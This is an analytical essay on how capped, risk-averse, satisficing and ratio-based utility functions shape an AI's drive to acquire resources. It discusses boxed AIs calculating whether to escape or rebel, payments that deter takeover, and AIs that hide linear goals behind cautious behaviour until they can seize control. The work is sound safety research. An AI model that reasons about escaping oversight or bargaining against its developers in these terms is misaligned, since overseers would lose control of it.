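If an agent's utility from n galaxies is 1 − e^(−n/k), it approaches an upper limit of 1. The first k galaxies bring the agent 63% of the way to that limit, and each further k galaxies close 63% of the remaining gap. If k is 1, the hundredth galaxy adds about 10⁻⁴³ times as much utility as the first. If k is 10¹², fifty times the number of galaxies within reach, the last reachable galaxy adds about 98% as much as the first.

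| k, in galaxies | Share of the maximum utility that all 20 billion would provide | Utility added by the last galaxy, if the first adds one unit | Sure offer as good as an even chance of all 20 billion or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | effectively 100% | a decimal point followed by more than 8 billion zeros | 0.69 |
| 10⁹ | 99.9999998% | 0.000000002 | 693 million |
| 10¹⁰ | 86% | 0.14 | 5.7 billion |
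| 10¹² | 2% | 0.98 | 9.95 billion |

So we learn little from knowing that an AI's goal has an upper limit. With k = 10¹², the AI would bargain almost as hard as an AI with a linear goal and want every galaxy nearly as much. It would behave differently only if the stakes were far larger than the reachable universe, as in the St Petersburg gamble.

None of these functions reaches its ceiling, so the marginal value always stays above zero. With k = 1 and a hundred galaxies, the agent's utility is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ below the maximum. It still has a reason to acquire another galaxy, but it should refuse if doing so would raise its risk of losing everything by more than that amount. A real machine might calculate no gain from another galaxy. An AI that stored its utility as an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number would round 1 − e^(−g) to exactly 1 from 38 galaxies upwards, though it could avoid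 this by tracking the shortfall instead.

An AI whose goal has an upper limit has no direct reason to acquire more resources once it reaches that limit. For example, once an AI that wants only 32 paperclips has made them, more galaxies have no direct value to it. It might still want some for indirect reasons, such as checking its count or defending its paperclips.

People who worry about conflict with AI have long been interested in goals with a low upper limit. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of winning. Whether such a system attacks depends on how the utility it expects from cooperating compares with the utilities of winning and losing. Shulman suggests that if we cannot make AI robustly safe, we might still reduce the danger by building systems that a small amount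 of resources would satisfy, or by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

### An AI that wants up to n copies

Salamon's talk gives a simple example of how the level at which an AI's utility is capped changes its behavior. The AI's utility is the number of copies of some genome X, up to a maximum of n. It can take a trillionth of the universe for certain or a 10% chance of all of it. Suppose each galaxy yields 10⁴⁰ copies, so all 20 billion galaxies yield 2 × 10⁵⁰.

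If n is small, the AI takes the guaranteed trillionth of the universe. This is a fiftieth of a galaxy, enough for 2 × 10³⁸ copies, so the AI can reach any n below that number. The rest of the universe has no direct value to it.

If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, the AI takes the 10% chance over the guaranteed trillionth. Its utility is linear in the number of copies up to n, and the gamble yields 100 billion times as many copies on average.

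If n is far larger still, the AI may lose interest in ordinary galaxies for a different reason. Salamon supposes that the AI gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to some strange physics that would provide enough resources for 10²⁰⁰ copies. That possibility contributes 10¹⁸⁰ copies to its expected total, while the known universe contributes at most 2 × 10⁵⁰. The AI then cares above all about its chance of finding and exploiting the new physics. As material for copies, all 20 billion galaxies together are worth no more to it than raising that chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

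Galaxies would still be useful for research, but Salamon points out that the ability to do physics experiments does not grow in proportion to how much of the universe one has. A comment on Yass's essay makes the same point about linear and convex agents, and suggests that a few galaxies might already be well past the point of diminishing returns. Such an agent would not risk those few for a chance of billions more. It would presumably still take the billions if it had nothing to lose, since each galaxy holds 10⁴⁰ copies and might also bring the discovery very slightly closer.

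The cap, n, has to be very high for this to happen. If n were 10⁶⁰, the new physics could provide at most 10⁶⁰ copies that count. At odds of 10⁻²⁰, that is an expected 10⁴⁰ copies, the same as from a single ordinary galaxy. The new physics outweighs the known universe only when n is above 2 × 10⁷⁰. When n is between about 10⁵⁰ and 10⁷⁰, the AI wants ordinary galaxies and values them linearly.

From reasoning like this, Shulman argues in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, the conference abstract for the same work, that very different utility functions tend to produce risk aversion in resources, with only a narrow class of exceptions. In the example, the exceptions are utility functions with caps roughly the size of the universe or somewhat above. Salamon likewise describes Omohundro's drive to acquire resources as general but weaker than linear.

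How narrow that class is depends on which goals are likely. A cap at 10⁶⁰ would be a strange coincidence, but a goal with no cap would not be strange. An uncapped AI is risk-averse about galaxies only if it lets a chance of 10⁻²⁰ dominate its plans. If it ignored such chances, as Sandberg and Manheim think it should ignore far smaller ones, it would go back to valuing galaxies linearly. In both cases it would still have a reason to collect galaxies.

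### Constant absolute risk aversion

Salamon begins the talk with an AI in a box that could try to escape. It thinks it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it is certain to get a reward. It should try to escape unless the reward is worth at least 80% as much to it as the universe. A linear AI would need a reward of at least 16 billion galaxies to cooperate, while an AI with a smooth ceiling and a k of one galaxy would need only about 1.6 galaxies.

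Forethought proposes that AI companies train their systems to have a utility function with an upper limit that a few hundred dollars would nearly reach. It recommends u = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects. This is the same curve as before, with 1/α in place of k. In the main example α is 0.01, so 1/α is $100.

An agent with this function has constant absolute risk aversion. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* that an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to such an agent, so it would take the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. But it would still turn down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600.

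Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. People promise to pay it x dollars if it cooperates, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. The universe is worth almost exactly 1 unit of utility, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperating is better if e^(−0.01x) is less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51, which means x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. Forethought rounds this up to $394.

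Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. The size of the universe does not affect the required payment. If p is the chance of payment and q is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment has to exceed (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)). Raising p to 90% lowers the required payment to $81, and lowering p to 50.1% raises it only to $622. If p is no higher than q, no payment is enough.

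This agent is extremely timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. It prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything there is. Forethought grants that this preference seems unwise, but argues that nothing would push a reflective AI to give it up. The AI maximizes expected utility, so no cycle of trades can leave it poorer. Many other risk-averse agents face the objection that a gamble they would refuse once becomes attractive if they can take it many times. That objection doesn't apply to an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, because it values two independent gambles at the sum of their separate values, and so dislikes a thousand unattractive gambles a thousand times as much as one.

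One of Forethought's other reasons for preferring this function to the power family is that it has an upper limit, which many members of that family lack. An AI with a logarithmic goal might accept a modest offer if rebellion could win it one universe, but for any given offer, a large enough prize would make rebellion more attractive.

The second reason is that the AI's choices don't depend on its wealth. Adding a fixed sum to every possible outcome multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same factor, so the AI ranks its options the same way and accepts the same bets with $1 in the bank as with $1 million. A logarithmic agent would become more willing to risk a given sum as it got richer, and so perhaps more willing to rebel. Choices that don't depend on wealth are also easier to train, because a trainer can tell whether an AI has chosen correctly without knowing how rich it thinks it is, what it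 expects to earn later, or whether it regards the money of its other copies as its own.

The value of α does not have to be exactly right. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would be nearly risk-neutral about sums of around $1,000, and its price in the example would be $3.9 million. Forethought thinks this could still be affordable for the labour of a superintelligence. If α were too large, the AI might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success when it could have had a 51% chance of $394, because $10 would already be nearly as good to it as any larger sum.

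### Objections

The bargain works only while the AI doubts that a rebellion would succeed. An AI certain of receiving $800 would have 99.97% of its maximum utility, so it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was higher than that, as a very powerful AI might. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their misalignment or help with research on making later systems safe. Salamon describes a similar middle range, in which the AI is strong enough to be dangerous but less sure of winning than of receiving its reward.

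Outsiders could also make the AI offers, but Forethought replies that they could not win it over by offering more. If the AI thinks its developer is 51% likely to keep a promise of $394 and an outsider is 50% likely to keep its own promise, it will stay with the developer even if the outsider offers the whole universe.

A more troubling problem is that the function has an upper limit but no lower limit. In Forethought's example, an AI wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and the same formula is applied to the number of blue minus the number of red. Two thousand red paperclips have a utility of about minus 485 million. A one in 100 million chance of that outcome lowers the AI's expected utility by almost five units, while all the blue paperclips in the universe could add only one. The AI would therefore give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid that risk.

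Such an AI might want to take over to prevent disasters. Forethought argues that a small payment would usually remove this motive as well. In its example, the chance of catastrophe (2,000 red paperclips) is 20% if the AI cooperates and 10% if it rebels. But the payment would let a cooperating AI make 394 blue paperclips in about half of the catastrophes it faced, making each of those only about 2% as bad by its own utility function. Cooperating is then equivalent to a 9.998% chance of full catastrophe, so the AI slightly prefers it to rebelling.

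The argument works only if the AI can receive and spend its money in a world where the catastrophe happens. It also fails when the danger is very small to begin with. If an instruction would multiply a tiny risk by 1,000, the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure of having money to spend in the catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises against giving this kind of risk aversion to an AI whose only final goal is to maximize welfare.

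If an AI cares about paperclips and not about money as such, its small purchases could have unpredictable effects on how many paperclips other people make over the centuries, so cooperating is risky too. A successful takeover might reduce this uncertainty. In a version of the example where victory would yield only 1,000 paperclips, Forethought calculates that the AI would have to be offered 393.18 paperclips to cooperate instead of 392.95, however large the uncertainty is. The difference shrinks as the number of paperclips gained by victory grows.

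It may also be hard to give an AI such a goal. An AI that values paperclips linearly, and can turn each dollar into the same number of them, must also value dollars linearly if it is rational and well informed. Training it to be risk-averse about dollars would have to change what it wants, what it believes or how well it reasons. Forethought expects training to change what it wants, since false beliefs and poor reasoning would harm its performance elsewhere in training. But the AI might instead keep its linear goal and act cautiously until it had a real chance to take over the world. Trainers can offer it gambles for small sums but cannot safely offer it that chance.

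In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose cautiously when the stakes were low. With the best methods, its rate of choosing the safe option at astronomical stakes rose from 2% to around 70%. They conclude that the caution carries over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but not yet consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

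Dhoot and colleagues tried a less direct method. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to always behave as though they had been given one. The training never included the test's format. When the researchers changed how they presented the choices, two of the four models stayed cautious more reliably than they did after training on the test's own kind of question. As a side effect, all four also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

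### What such an agent would stake on a galaxy

Suppose training did produce an AI with constant absolute risk aversion, and that it could spend its own resources on a probe, losing what it spent if the probe failed. However large the prize, it should launch only if the cost is below (1/α) × ln(1/f), where α is its coefficient of risk aversion and f is the chance of failure. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI would pay at most $69 for an even chance of success, and at most $1,382 if the chance of failure were one in a million. Forethought notes that AIs of this kind would be extremely reluctant to invest in risky assets, which makes it very hard for them to grow rich. The same reluctance would make it very hard for them to pay for a space programme.

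The result is very different if the scale k is one galaxy instead of $100. Suppose launching a probe uses up a billionth of a galaxy, far more than Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates imply. The AI should launch it if the chance of gaining one more galaxy is better than about 1.6 in a billion. Its attitude to a fixed stake does not depend on its wealth, so the same threshold applies whether it has one galaxy or 10 billion.

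A risk of losing everything it has could stop this AI from expanding. With one galaxy, it would accept up to a 37% chance of losing it in exchange for a chance of getting all the rest. With ten galaxies, it would accept a risk of no more than about one in 22,000, and with a hundred, no more than 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each launch carried even a tiny risk of losing everything, for example because a probe's copies might turn against the AI, it would stop expanding after a few dozen galaxies. A linear AI facing the same risk would continue until nearly all the galaxies were taken.

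## Why an agent that has reached its target may still want more

Bostrom argues that an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring galaxies after it has made them. It could use extra resources to check that there are 32 paperclips and that each meets the specification, then run a second batch of tests, and a third. Each batch would be worth much less than the one before, but the AI would keep testing, and keep gathering resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

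Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* returns to the problem, using the example of an AI that manages a factory. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom argues that asking for exactly one million wouldn't solve the problem, because a reasonable AI never gives zero probability to having failed, so counting the paperclips again has a higher expected utility than stopping. He calls this infrastructure profusion, where an AI builds an enormous apparatus to serve a modest goal.

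The argument has four premises:

- The AI maximises expected utility, so it takes every improvement, however small.
- It is never certain that it has met its target, or that the target will stay met.
- More resources reduce this doubt.
- Nothing else the AI cares about competes for the resources or suffers from their use.

The exact wording of the target also matters. Suppose an AI has to make at least 32 good paperclips, and each one has an independent 1% chance of being defective. If it makes only 32, there is a 27.5% chance that it falls short. With eight spares, it falls short only if nine or more are defective, which has a chance of about two in 10 billion. So a little extra wire removes nearly all of this doubt. An AI that wants exactly one million paperclips can't use spares, because a surplus would also be a failure, so it has to count and inspect. In both cases, the remaining doubts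 are about errors that would affect all the paperclips at once, such as a false memory, a faulty sensor or a mistaken idea of what a paperclip is.

### What another check is worth

The AI should run another check if

fall in the probability of failure × value at stake > cost

For a goal with a cap, we can set the difference in utility between meeting the target and missing it at 1. The AI weighs this against whatever utility it expects to lose elsewhere by checking whether it has met the target.

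A check makes success more likely only if it might reveal a fault that the AI could then repair. In the standard model that Bostrom describes, the value of information is the expected utility of the best decisions made with it minus that of the best decisions made without it, so information that could never change a decision is worth nothing.

Suppose an AI has devoted one galaxy to checking whether it has reached its target, and there is still a one in a billion chance that it has failed in a way it could discover and fix. Suppose also that this chance halves with each tenfold increase in the resources used for checking. With g galaxies, the chance is then about 10⁻⁹ × g^(−0.3). If the AI's paperclips are on Earth, the results of the checks have to get back there, so only the nearest 2 billion galaxies are useful.

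| Galaxies used for checking | Chance of an undiscovered failure | Utility added by one more galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1 in 2 billion | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 billion | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 million | 1 in 64 billion | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 2 billion | 1 in 630 billion | 2.4 × 10⁻²² |

Each additional galaxy is worth something to the AI, so it would take all 2 billion if it gave up nothing to get them. But together they are worth only about a billionth as much to it as its paperclips, and half of that value comes from the first nine it adds.

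The matter and energy a probe uses up would not stop this AI from sending it, as long as the AI gains more checking capacity than it puts in.

The assumed rate at which doubt falls could easily be wrong. If checks are independent and each misses half of all faults, ten checks reduce the doubt about a thousandfold, and a hundred reduce it by a factor of about 10³⁰. The AI could run a hundred checks with equipment that fits on a desk, and after that, the resources of another galaxy would reduce the doubt very little. But if every check relies on the same mistaken idea of a paperclip, a billion checks are no better than one. Bostrom also notes that a superintelligence may think it quite likely that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence. Acquiring more galaxies, which might themselves be simulated, would do little to settle that question.

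An AI could remain uncertain forever about whether it has reached its target and still have no reason to go on checking. Bostrom's claim that the AI can never be certain is easier to defend than the claim that more resources always reduce its doubt. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines the AI building a huge computer to clarify its thinking, in case it has failed in some obscure way. That might expose a conceptual mistake that no inspection would catch. But it is hard to say how likely a second galaxy of computers would be to find a mistake that the first had missed.

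### Stopping at good enough

The argument would not apply to an agent that doesn't maximise. An AI could instead satisfice, meaning that it chooses an option that is good enough and moves on to the next problem. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the book, recalls Herbert Simon's observation that people usually do this.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that satisficing may not be much safer than maximising. Its example is a satisficer that values paperclips linearly and has a target of nine. Once the satisficer is 90% sure it has made ten, its expected total is nine, so it is content and neither makes more nor recounts. But first it has to find a plan that reaches the target. A maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well as the satisficer, because wherever their choices differ, the maximiser's has the higher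 expected utility. For an AI that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser might be simpler than working out a complicated plan. A commenter adds that the satisficer might instead build a separate maximiser to do the work, which could carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had met its target.

Several readers objected that a satisficer that could reach its target anyway would have no need to change. Another reader gave a counterexample. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, ten. She would accept the nine because they meet her target, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. If she became a maximiser, she would hold out for ten, raising her expected total to nine. Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose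 a whole plan in advance and stick to it, but in this game she would then act just as a maximiser would.

Whether such an agent keeps checking depends on what its cap applies to. Armstrong's satisficer in effect caps the expected number of paperclips at nine, or min(E[n], 9). Another reader points out that it would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that capped the actual number, maximising E[min(n, 9)], would reject that gamble and make nine paperclips instead. But it would be a maximiser with a capped goal, so Bostrom's argument would apply to it again.

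A cap on the expected number removes the reason to recount, but it doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose. Bostrom considers an AI that is satisfied with a 95% probability of success. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that the AI might not choose a method people would find natural. Filling the nearest million galaxies with inspectors would also give a probability above 95%. Danaher doesn't know what to make of this, since Bostrom seems to think the risk remains significant however far-fetched the possibilities become. It seems that a satisficer could end up taking galaxies, but once an acceptable plan is under way, its goal gives it no reason either to take another galaxy or to leave one alone.

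Taylor's quantilizer is a more precise version of satisficing. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the design, explains that a quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent of the distribution. If it picks from the top 1%, its expected harm is at most 100 times that of following the original distribution. For example, if a person doing the job would have a one in a trillion chance of launching self-copying probes, the quantilizer's chance would be at most one in 10 billion, however useful the probes might be for checking paperclips.

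This also partly answers Armstrong. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but it isn't a good way to quantilize, because it can be a very improbable action under the original distribution. Much depends on how designers specify that distribution. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The protection also weakens as the AI makes more decisions. With a one in 10 billion chance per decision, an AI that made 10 billion decisions could be more likely than not to launch the probes at some point. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project that goes further and tries to do without a utility function.

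### Other uses and deadlines

People don't recount their paperclips forever, partly because they have other things to do. Bostrom's argument allows for this, since the AI keeps testing only while no alternative has a higher expected utility. An AI that wanted 32 paperclips and as many digits of pi as possible would soon switch nearly all its computers from counting to calculating. But it would want more galaxies than before, because it could also use them to calculate pi. If its second goal were also capped, it might have more to check, just as an AI that wants a designer suit and a designer watch has two things that could be fake. So another goal can stop the checking without stopping expansion, unless expansion would harm that goal.

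A deadline can instead give an agent reason not to acquire resources. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia would be irrational to develop advanced technology or hoard resources first, because that would make you wait longer.

That explains why Sia goes straight to the store, but not what it does when it gets back. It might have brought the wrong carton, or its memory of the trip might be false. If a check revealed a mistake, a late delivery would be better than none. So checking still has some value, and Sia could have a reason to acquire galaxies to help it check, even after delivering the milk.

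If the goal is instead to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, checking in the eleventh minute has no value, because it's too late to fix a failure. The same is true of an AI that has to make a million paperclips today. It might never be certain that the deadline had passed, since its clock could be wrong. But the nearest large galaxies are millions of light years away, so the clock would have to be wrong by millions of years for a probe sent there to be of any use.

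A target that repeats, such as exactly 10 million paperclips every year, never expires, so the AI can always use what it learns from a recount to do better next year. But taking over the Earth to check this year's total would put next year's paperclips at risk, because it could provoke people to resist or disrupt production in some way the AI hadn't foreseen. After a few thousand recounts, either seems much more likely than a mistake in the count.

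### When expansion adds danger

The same comparison applies to other galaxies. If expansion can endanger the paperclips, the marginal value of a galaxy is

(fall in the chance of an undiscovered failure − rise in the chance of losing the paperclips) × value at stake

This is negative whenever the added danger is greater than the doubt removed. In the earlier example, each galaxy removes less doubt than the one before. If each also adds the same small danger, then past some point the AI is better off without more.

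| Danger added by each galaxy | Number of galaxies at which the AI should stop |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 10⁻¹² | about 80 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | about 16,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 113 million |
| less than 2.4 × 10⁻²² | all 2 billion |

A linear AI that risked losing everything would keep taking galaxies until the risk per galaxy was about one divided by the number it already had. At a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ per galaxy, it would take all 20 billion, while the 32-paperclip AI would stop at 16,000.

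The AI's own copies are one source of danger, because a copy that comes to want something else could return and use the paperclips as raw material. Bostrom expects most agents to try to prevent changes to their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them. But an agent might, for example, discard part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. If that is right, an AI can't rely on its copies to stay loyal merely because they are intelligent, and would have to ensure their loyalty in some other way.

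Copies of the AI in the 18 billion galaxies that are too far away to return from could never threaten the paperclips. But nothing in those galaxies could help with checking either, so the AI has no reason to send copies there.

Rivals are another source of danger, and expansion might provoke them. One commenter on Armstrong's essay suggests that a satisficer would rather make modest requests that others will probably grant than try to take over the world and risk defeat. Gallow similarly argues that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. Bostrom accepts that the possibility of other powerful superintelligences complicates the case for acquiring resources in ways we don't yet fully understand.

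This kind of danger may depend on whether the AI expands at all rather than on how far. In the example, all the available galaxies together reduce the AI's doubt by one in a billion. If leaving home had more than a one in a billion chance of provoking a rival that would destroy the paperclips, the AI should stay at home. If the chance were lower and later galaxies added no danger, it should take all 2 billion. It is hard to see how an AI could be sure that the chance was that low.

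The AI can greatly reduce its doubt before leaving home by using the resources of a planet or a star to recount the paperclips, replace its sensors and rethink its definitions. By the time it considers another galaxy, the remaining doubt is likely to be very small, so a very small danger is enough to outweigh it. The AI could also wait until it understood the dangers better. A delay of 50 million years would raise its final doubt by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

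If dangerous rivals already exist, however, staying at home might be riskier than expanding. The AI could then want galaxies for defence, and the danger term could have the opposite sign. It might value galaxies far more for defence than for counting.

### From useful to sought without limit

Gallow argues that Bostrom's convergence thesis relies on a mistaken inference from the fact that resources are useful to the conclusion that agents will pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and might fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, what the agent would have to give up to pursue it, and how likely the agent is to succeed.

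In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make agents with a wide range of goals more likely to achieve them. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they will do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state may seek power without wanting to obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people in them.

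Both objections concern agents that care about other things. By stipulation, the 32-paperclip AI has only one goal, so it has no scruples about robbing banks and no better use for its time. Taking unclaimed galaxies also robs no one. The inference from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is therefore easier to make for distant galaxies than for resources on Earth.

But the example works only because it leaves out everything else the AI might care about. Some people have suggested to Gallow that resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this already assumes something about its desires. With a capped goal, the assumption has to be extremely precise. If the AI disliked expansion more than a billionth as much as it valued its paperclips, it would leave all 2 billion galaxies alone. The same dislike would matter very little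 to a linear AI.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If an action promotes a goal whenever it makes success more likely, then recounting the paperclips in another galaxy promotes the AI's goal, but only by about two parts in 10 billion. The argument for endless expansion requires that this increase be a reason to act and that no reason against acting be at least as strong.

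Thorstad objects that some of the dangers in formal models of power-seeking have simple fixes, such as risk aversion and a limit on utility. A limit alone isn't enough here, since the 32-paperclip AI already has one. But Thorstad also suggests multiplying the utility of each action by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. Under that rule, the 32-paperclip AI would not expand if doing so lowered this probability by more than one part in a billion, because that is the most expansion could add to its chance of success. Bostrom also allows for such remedies in *Superintelligence*, where he says the AI has no reason to stop unless its motivation system is of a special kind or its goal penalises plans with very wide effects.

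However, a rule like Thorstad's has to work even if a clever AI searches for loopholes. An AI that wanted only to satisfy the rule might look for ways to expand that people would approve of or never find out about. Thorstad thinks that anyone who considers fixes like this rule too hard to build has to argue for that view rather than assume it.

Gallow also tests the convergence thesis formally, by supposing that we know nothing about Sia's desires and should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. Sia's desires assign a number to every way the world could be, and the numbers are independent of one another. Gallow proves that, for any two actions, such as launching probes and not launching them, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

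When Sia has three or more actions to choose from, some biases appear, including one toward actions that leave less to chance. In one illustration, the probabilities of choosing each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%, starting with the action that leaves least to chance. This bias would not necessarily make an AI go on checking its paperclips, because Gallow's measure covers everything about how the world might turn out. Sending probes to a billion galaxies might make the AI slightly surer of its paperclips but much less sure of everything else.

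Sia is also more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later. Launching a probe could do that, since each new galaxy brings new decisions. But Gallow warns that this is not a bias towards survival or power. If Sia can play Russian roulette repeatedly, and the game ends as soon as it takes a safe option, this bias makes it more likely to play. An agent with this bias might launch probes when a cautious agent that only counts paperclips would not.

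These results describe what to expect from an agent whose goals we know nothing about. They don't show that a particular goal gives no reason to expand. In Gallow's random sample, how much Sia values one possible world tells us nothing about how much it values another. An AI that cares only about having 32 paperclips equally values every world that contains them, so it would almost never turn up in such a sample. Thorstad objects that any approach that ignores designers' choices leaves out what they are likely to build, which is what we most need to know.

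*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds at least an element of truth in the convergence thesis, but also that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they provide unless we know something about its final goals. For example, Gallow notes that Sia, a hypothetical AI, might prefer not to know what the future holds. An AI with that preference could have a reason not to recount its 32 paperclips, even if it still had some doubt about the number.

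## Goals about counts, shares and averages

An AI that wants 32 paperclips and an AI that wants as many as possible both have goals about a count. An AI might instead want most paperclips to be blue, or the average paperclip to be well made. These goals are about ratios, and how much the AI can raise a ratio by acquiring another galaxy depends on what else exists, including things the AI did not make and can never reach.

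### Shares

Suppose an AI wants to turn the largest possible share of all reachable matter into paperclips. If it has converted x of the T reachable galaxies, its utility is x/T. Each galaxy adds 1/T, so the goal is linear.

Unlike a plain count, this goal also has an upper limit, since a share can't exceed 1. That limit always matches what the universe can supply, however large the universe turns out to be. If a count had a cap, it would be a strange coincidence for the cap to equal exactly that amount.

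Uncertainty about T affects this AI differently from one whose goal is a count. If it thinks it is equally likely to be able to reach 2 billion galaxies or 20 billion, each galaxy is worth ten times as much to it in the smaller case, so it would plan mainly for the smaller case. The exact wording of the goal also matters, because galaxies keep passing out of reach. An AI that owned the Local Group and wanted the largest share of whatever was still reachable could get to 100% by waiting 150 billion years.

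Suppose an AI wants the largest possible share of existing paperclips to be blue. With b blue paperclips and r of other colors, its utility is b/(b + r), and one more blue paperclip adds about r/(b + r)². If no paperclips of other colors exist, a single blue paperclip brings the share to 100%, and more would add nothing.

If there are a million red paperclips, the AI can use a galaxy to make 10⁴⁰ blue ones, which leaves it about 10⁻³⁴ short of 100%. A second galaxy would halve that shortfall. Melting down the million red paperclips would remove it completely, and the AI could do that without leaving Earth. Removing a red paperclip is worth b/r times as much as adding a blue one, so once most paperclips are blue, the AI gains more from each one it melts than from each one it makes. (It might also want to stop people from making more red ones.)

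A third AI might want to own as large a share as possible of all the galaxies that anyone owns. Galaxies would then be what economists call a positional good, one whose value to someone depends on how much of it others have. If the AI has x galaxies and its rivals have y, its utility is x/(x + y), and claiming one more unowned galaxy adds about y/(x + y)². This gain is positive as long as rivals own any galaxies, and zero otherwise.

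Capturing a galaxy from a rival adds more to the AI's share, 1/(x + y), because it also reduces the rival's holdings. Suppose the AI has 90 galaxies and a rival has 10. Settling an empty galaxy raises the AI's share by about 0.1 percentage points, while capturing one from the rival raises it by a full point. The further ahead the AI is, the more it prefers conquest to settlement. Once every galaxy has an owner, x + y no longer changes, so the goal is linear again.

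Two AIs of this kind that start with one galaxy each have half of the total. If both expand equally fast, they end up with 10 billion galaxies each and still have half. But if only one expands, the other's share falls to one in 20 billion, so each has a strong reason to expand even though neither gains when both do. A treaty limiting them to one galaxy each would suit them as well as dividing the universe, provided each could check that the other was complying. For two linear AIs, the treaty would be far worse than dividing the universe.

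An AI that sees no rivals might still suspect that one exists. If it has one galaxy and thinks there is a 1% chance of a rival with 10 billion, acquiring another galaxy raises its expected share by about 10⁻¹². That gain makes expansion worthwhile if the AI gives up nothing to expand, and it disappears only if the AI becomes certain that it has no rivals.

### Averages

Suppose the universe contains N paperclips with an average quality of m, and an AI adds n more of quality q. The new average is (Nm + nq)/(N + n), so the AI has changed it by

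n(q − m)/(N + n)

One more paperclip then adds about N(q − m)/(N + n)². This is the formula for a share against rivals multiplied by q − m, with the number of existing paperclips in place of the number of rivals' galaxies.

If no paperclips exist yet, the average is q, however many the AI makes. It would do best to make one superb paperclip and stop. A second, slightly worse paperclip would lower its utility. More galaxies might help it design a better paperclip, but they would have no direct value.

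If N is much larger than n, the change is close to n(q − m)/N, which is linear in n. For this to hold however much the AI expands, N must be much larger than the most it could add. Suppose people have already made a trillion mediocre paperclips. The AI could match that number with 10⁻²⁸ of a galaxy and get half of the possible improvement. One full galaxy would get all but about 10⁻²⁸ of it, so the AI would have little reason to want a second. All 20 billion galaxies would add nearly equal amounts only if far more than 2 × 10⁵⁰ paperclips already existed.

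The background also affects what the AI would make. Suppose it could use a galaxy to make either 10⁴⁰ plain paperclips of quality 1 or 10³⁸ superb ones of quality 50. With no background, it would choose the superb ones. With a vast background of quality 0, it would choose the plain ones, because 10⁴⁰ × 1 is more than 10³⁸ × 50. If that background instead had a quality of 0.9, the AI would choose the superb ones again, because they would raise the average about five times as much. If the background were better than anything the AI could make, every new paperclip would lower the average, so the AI would have no direct use for a galaxy.

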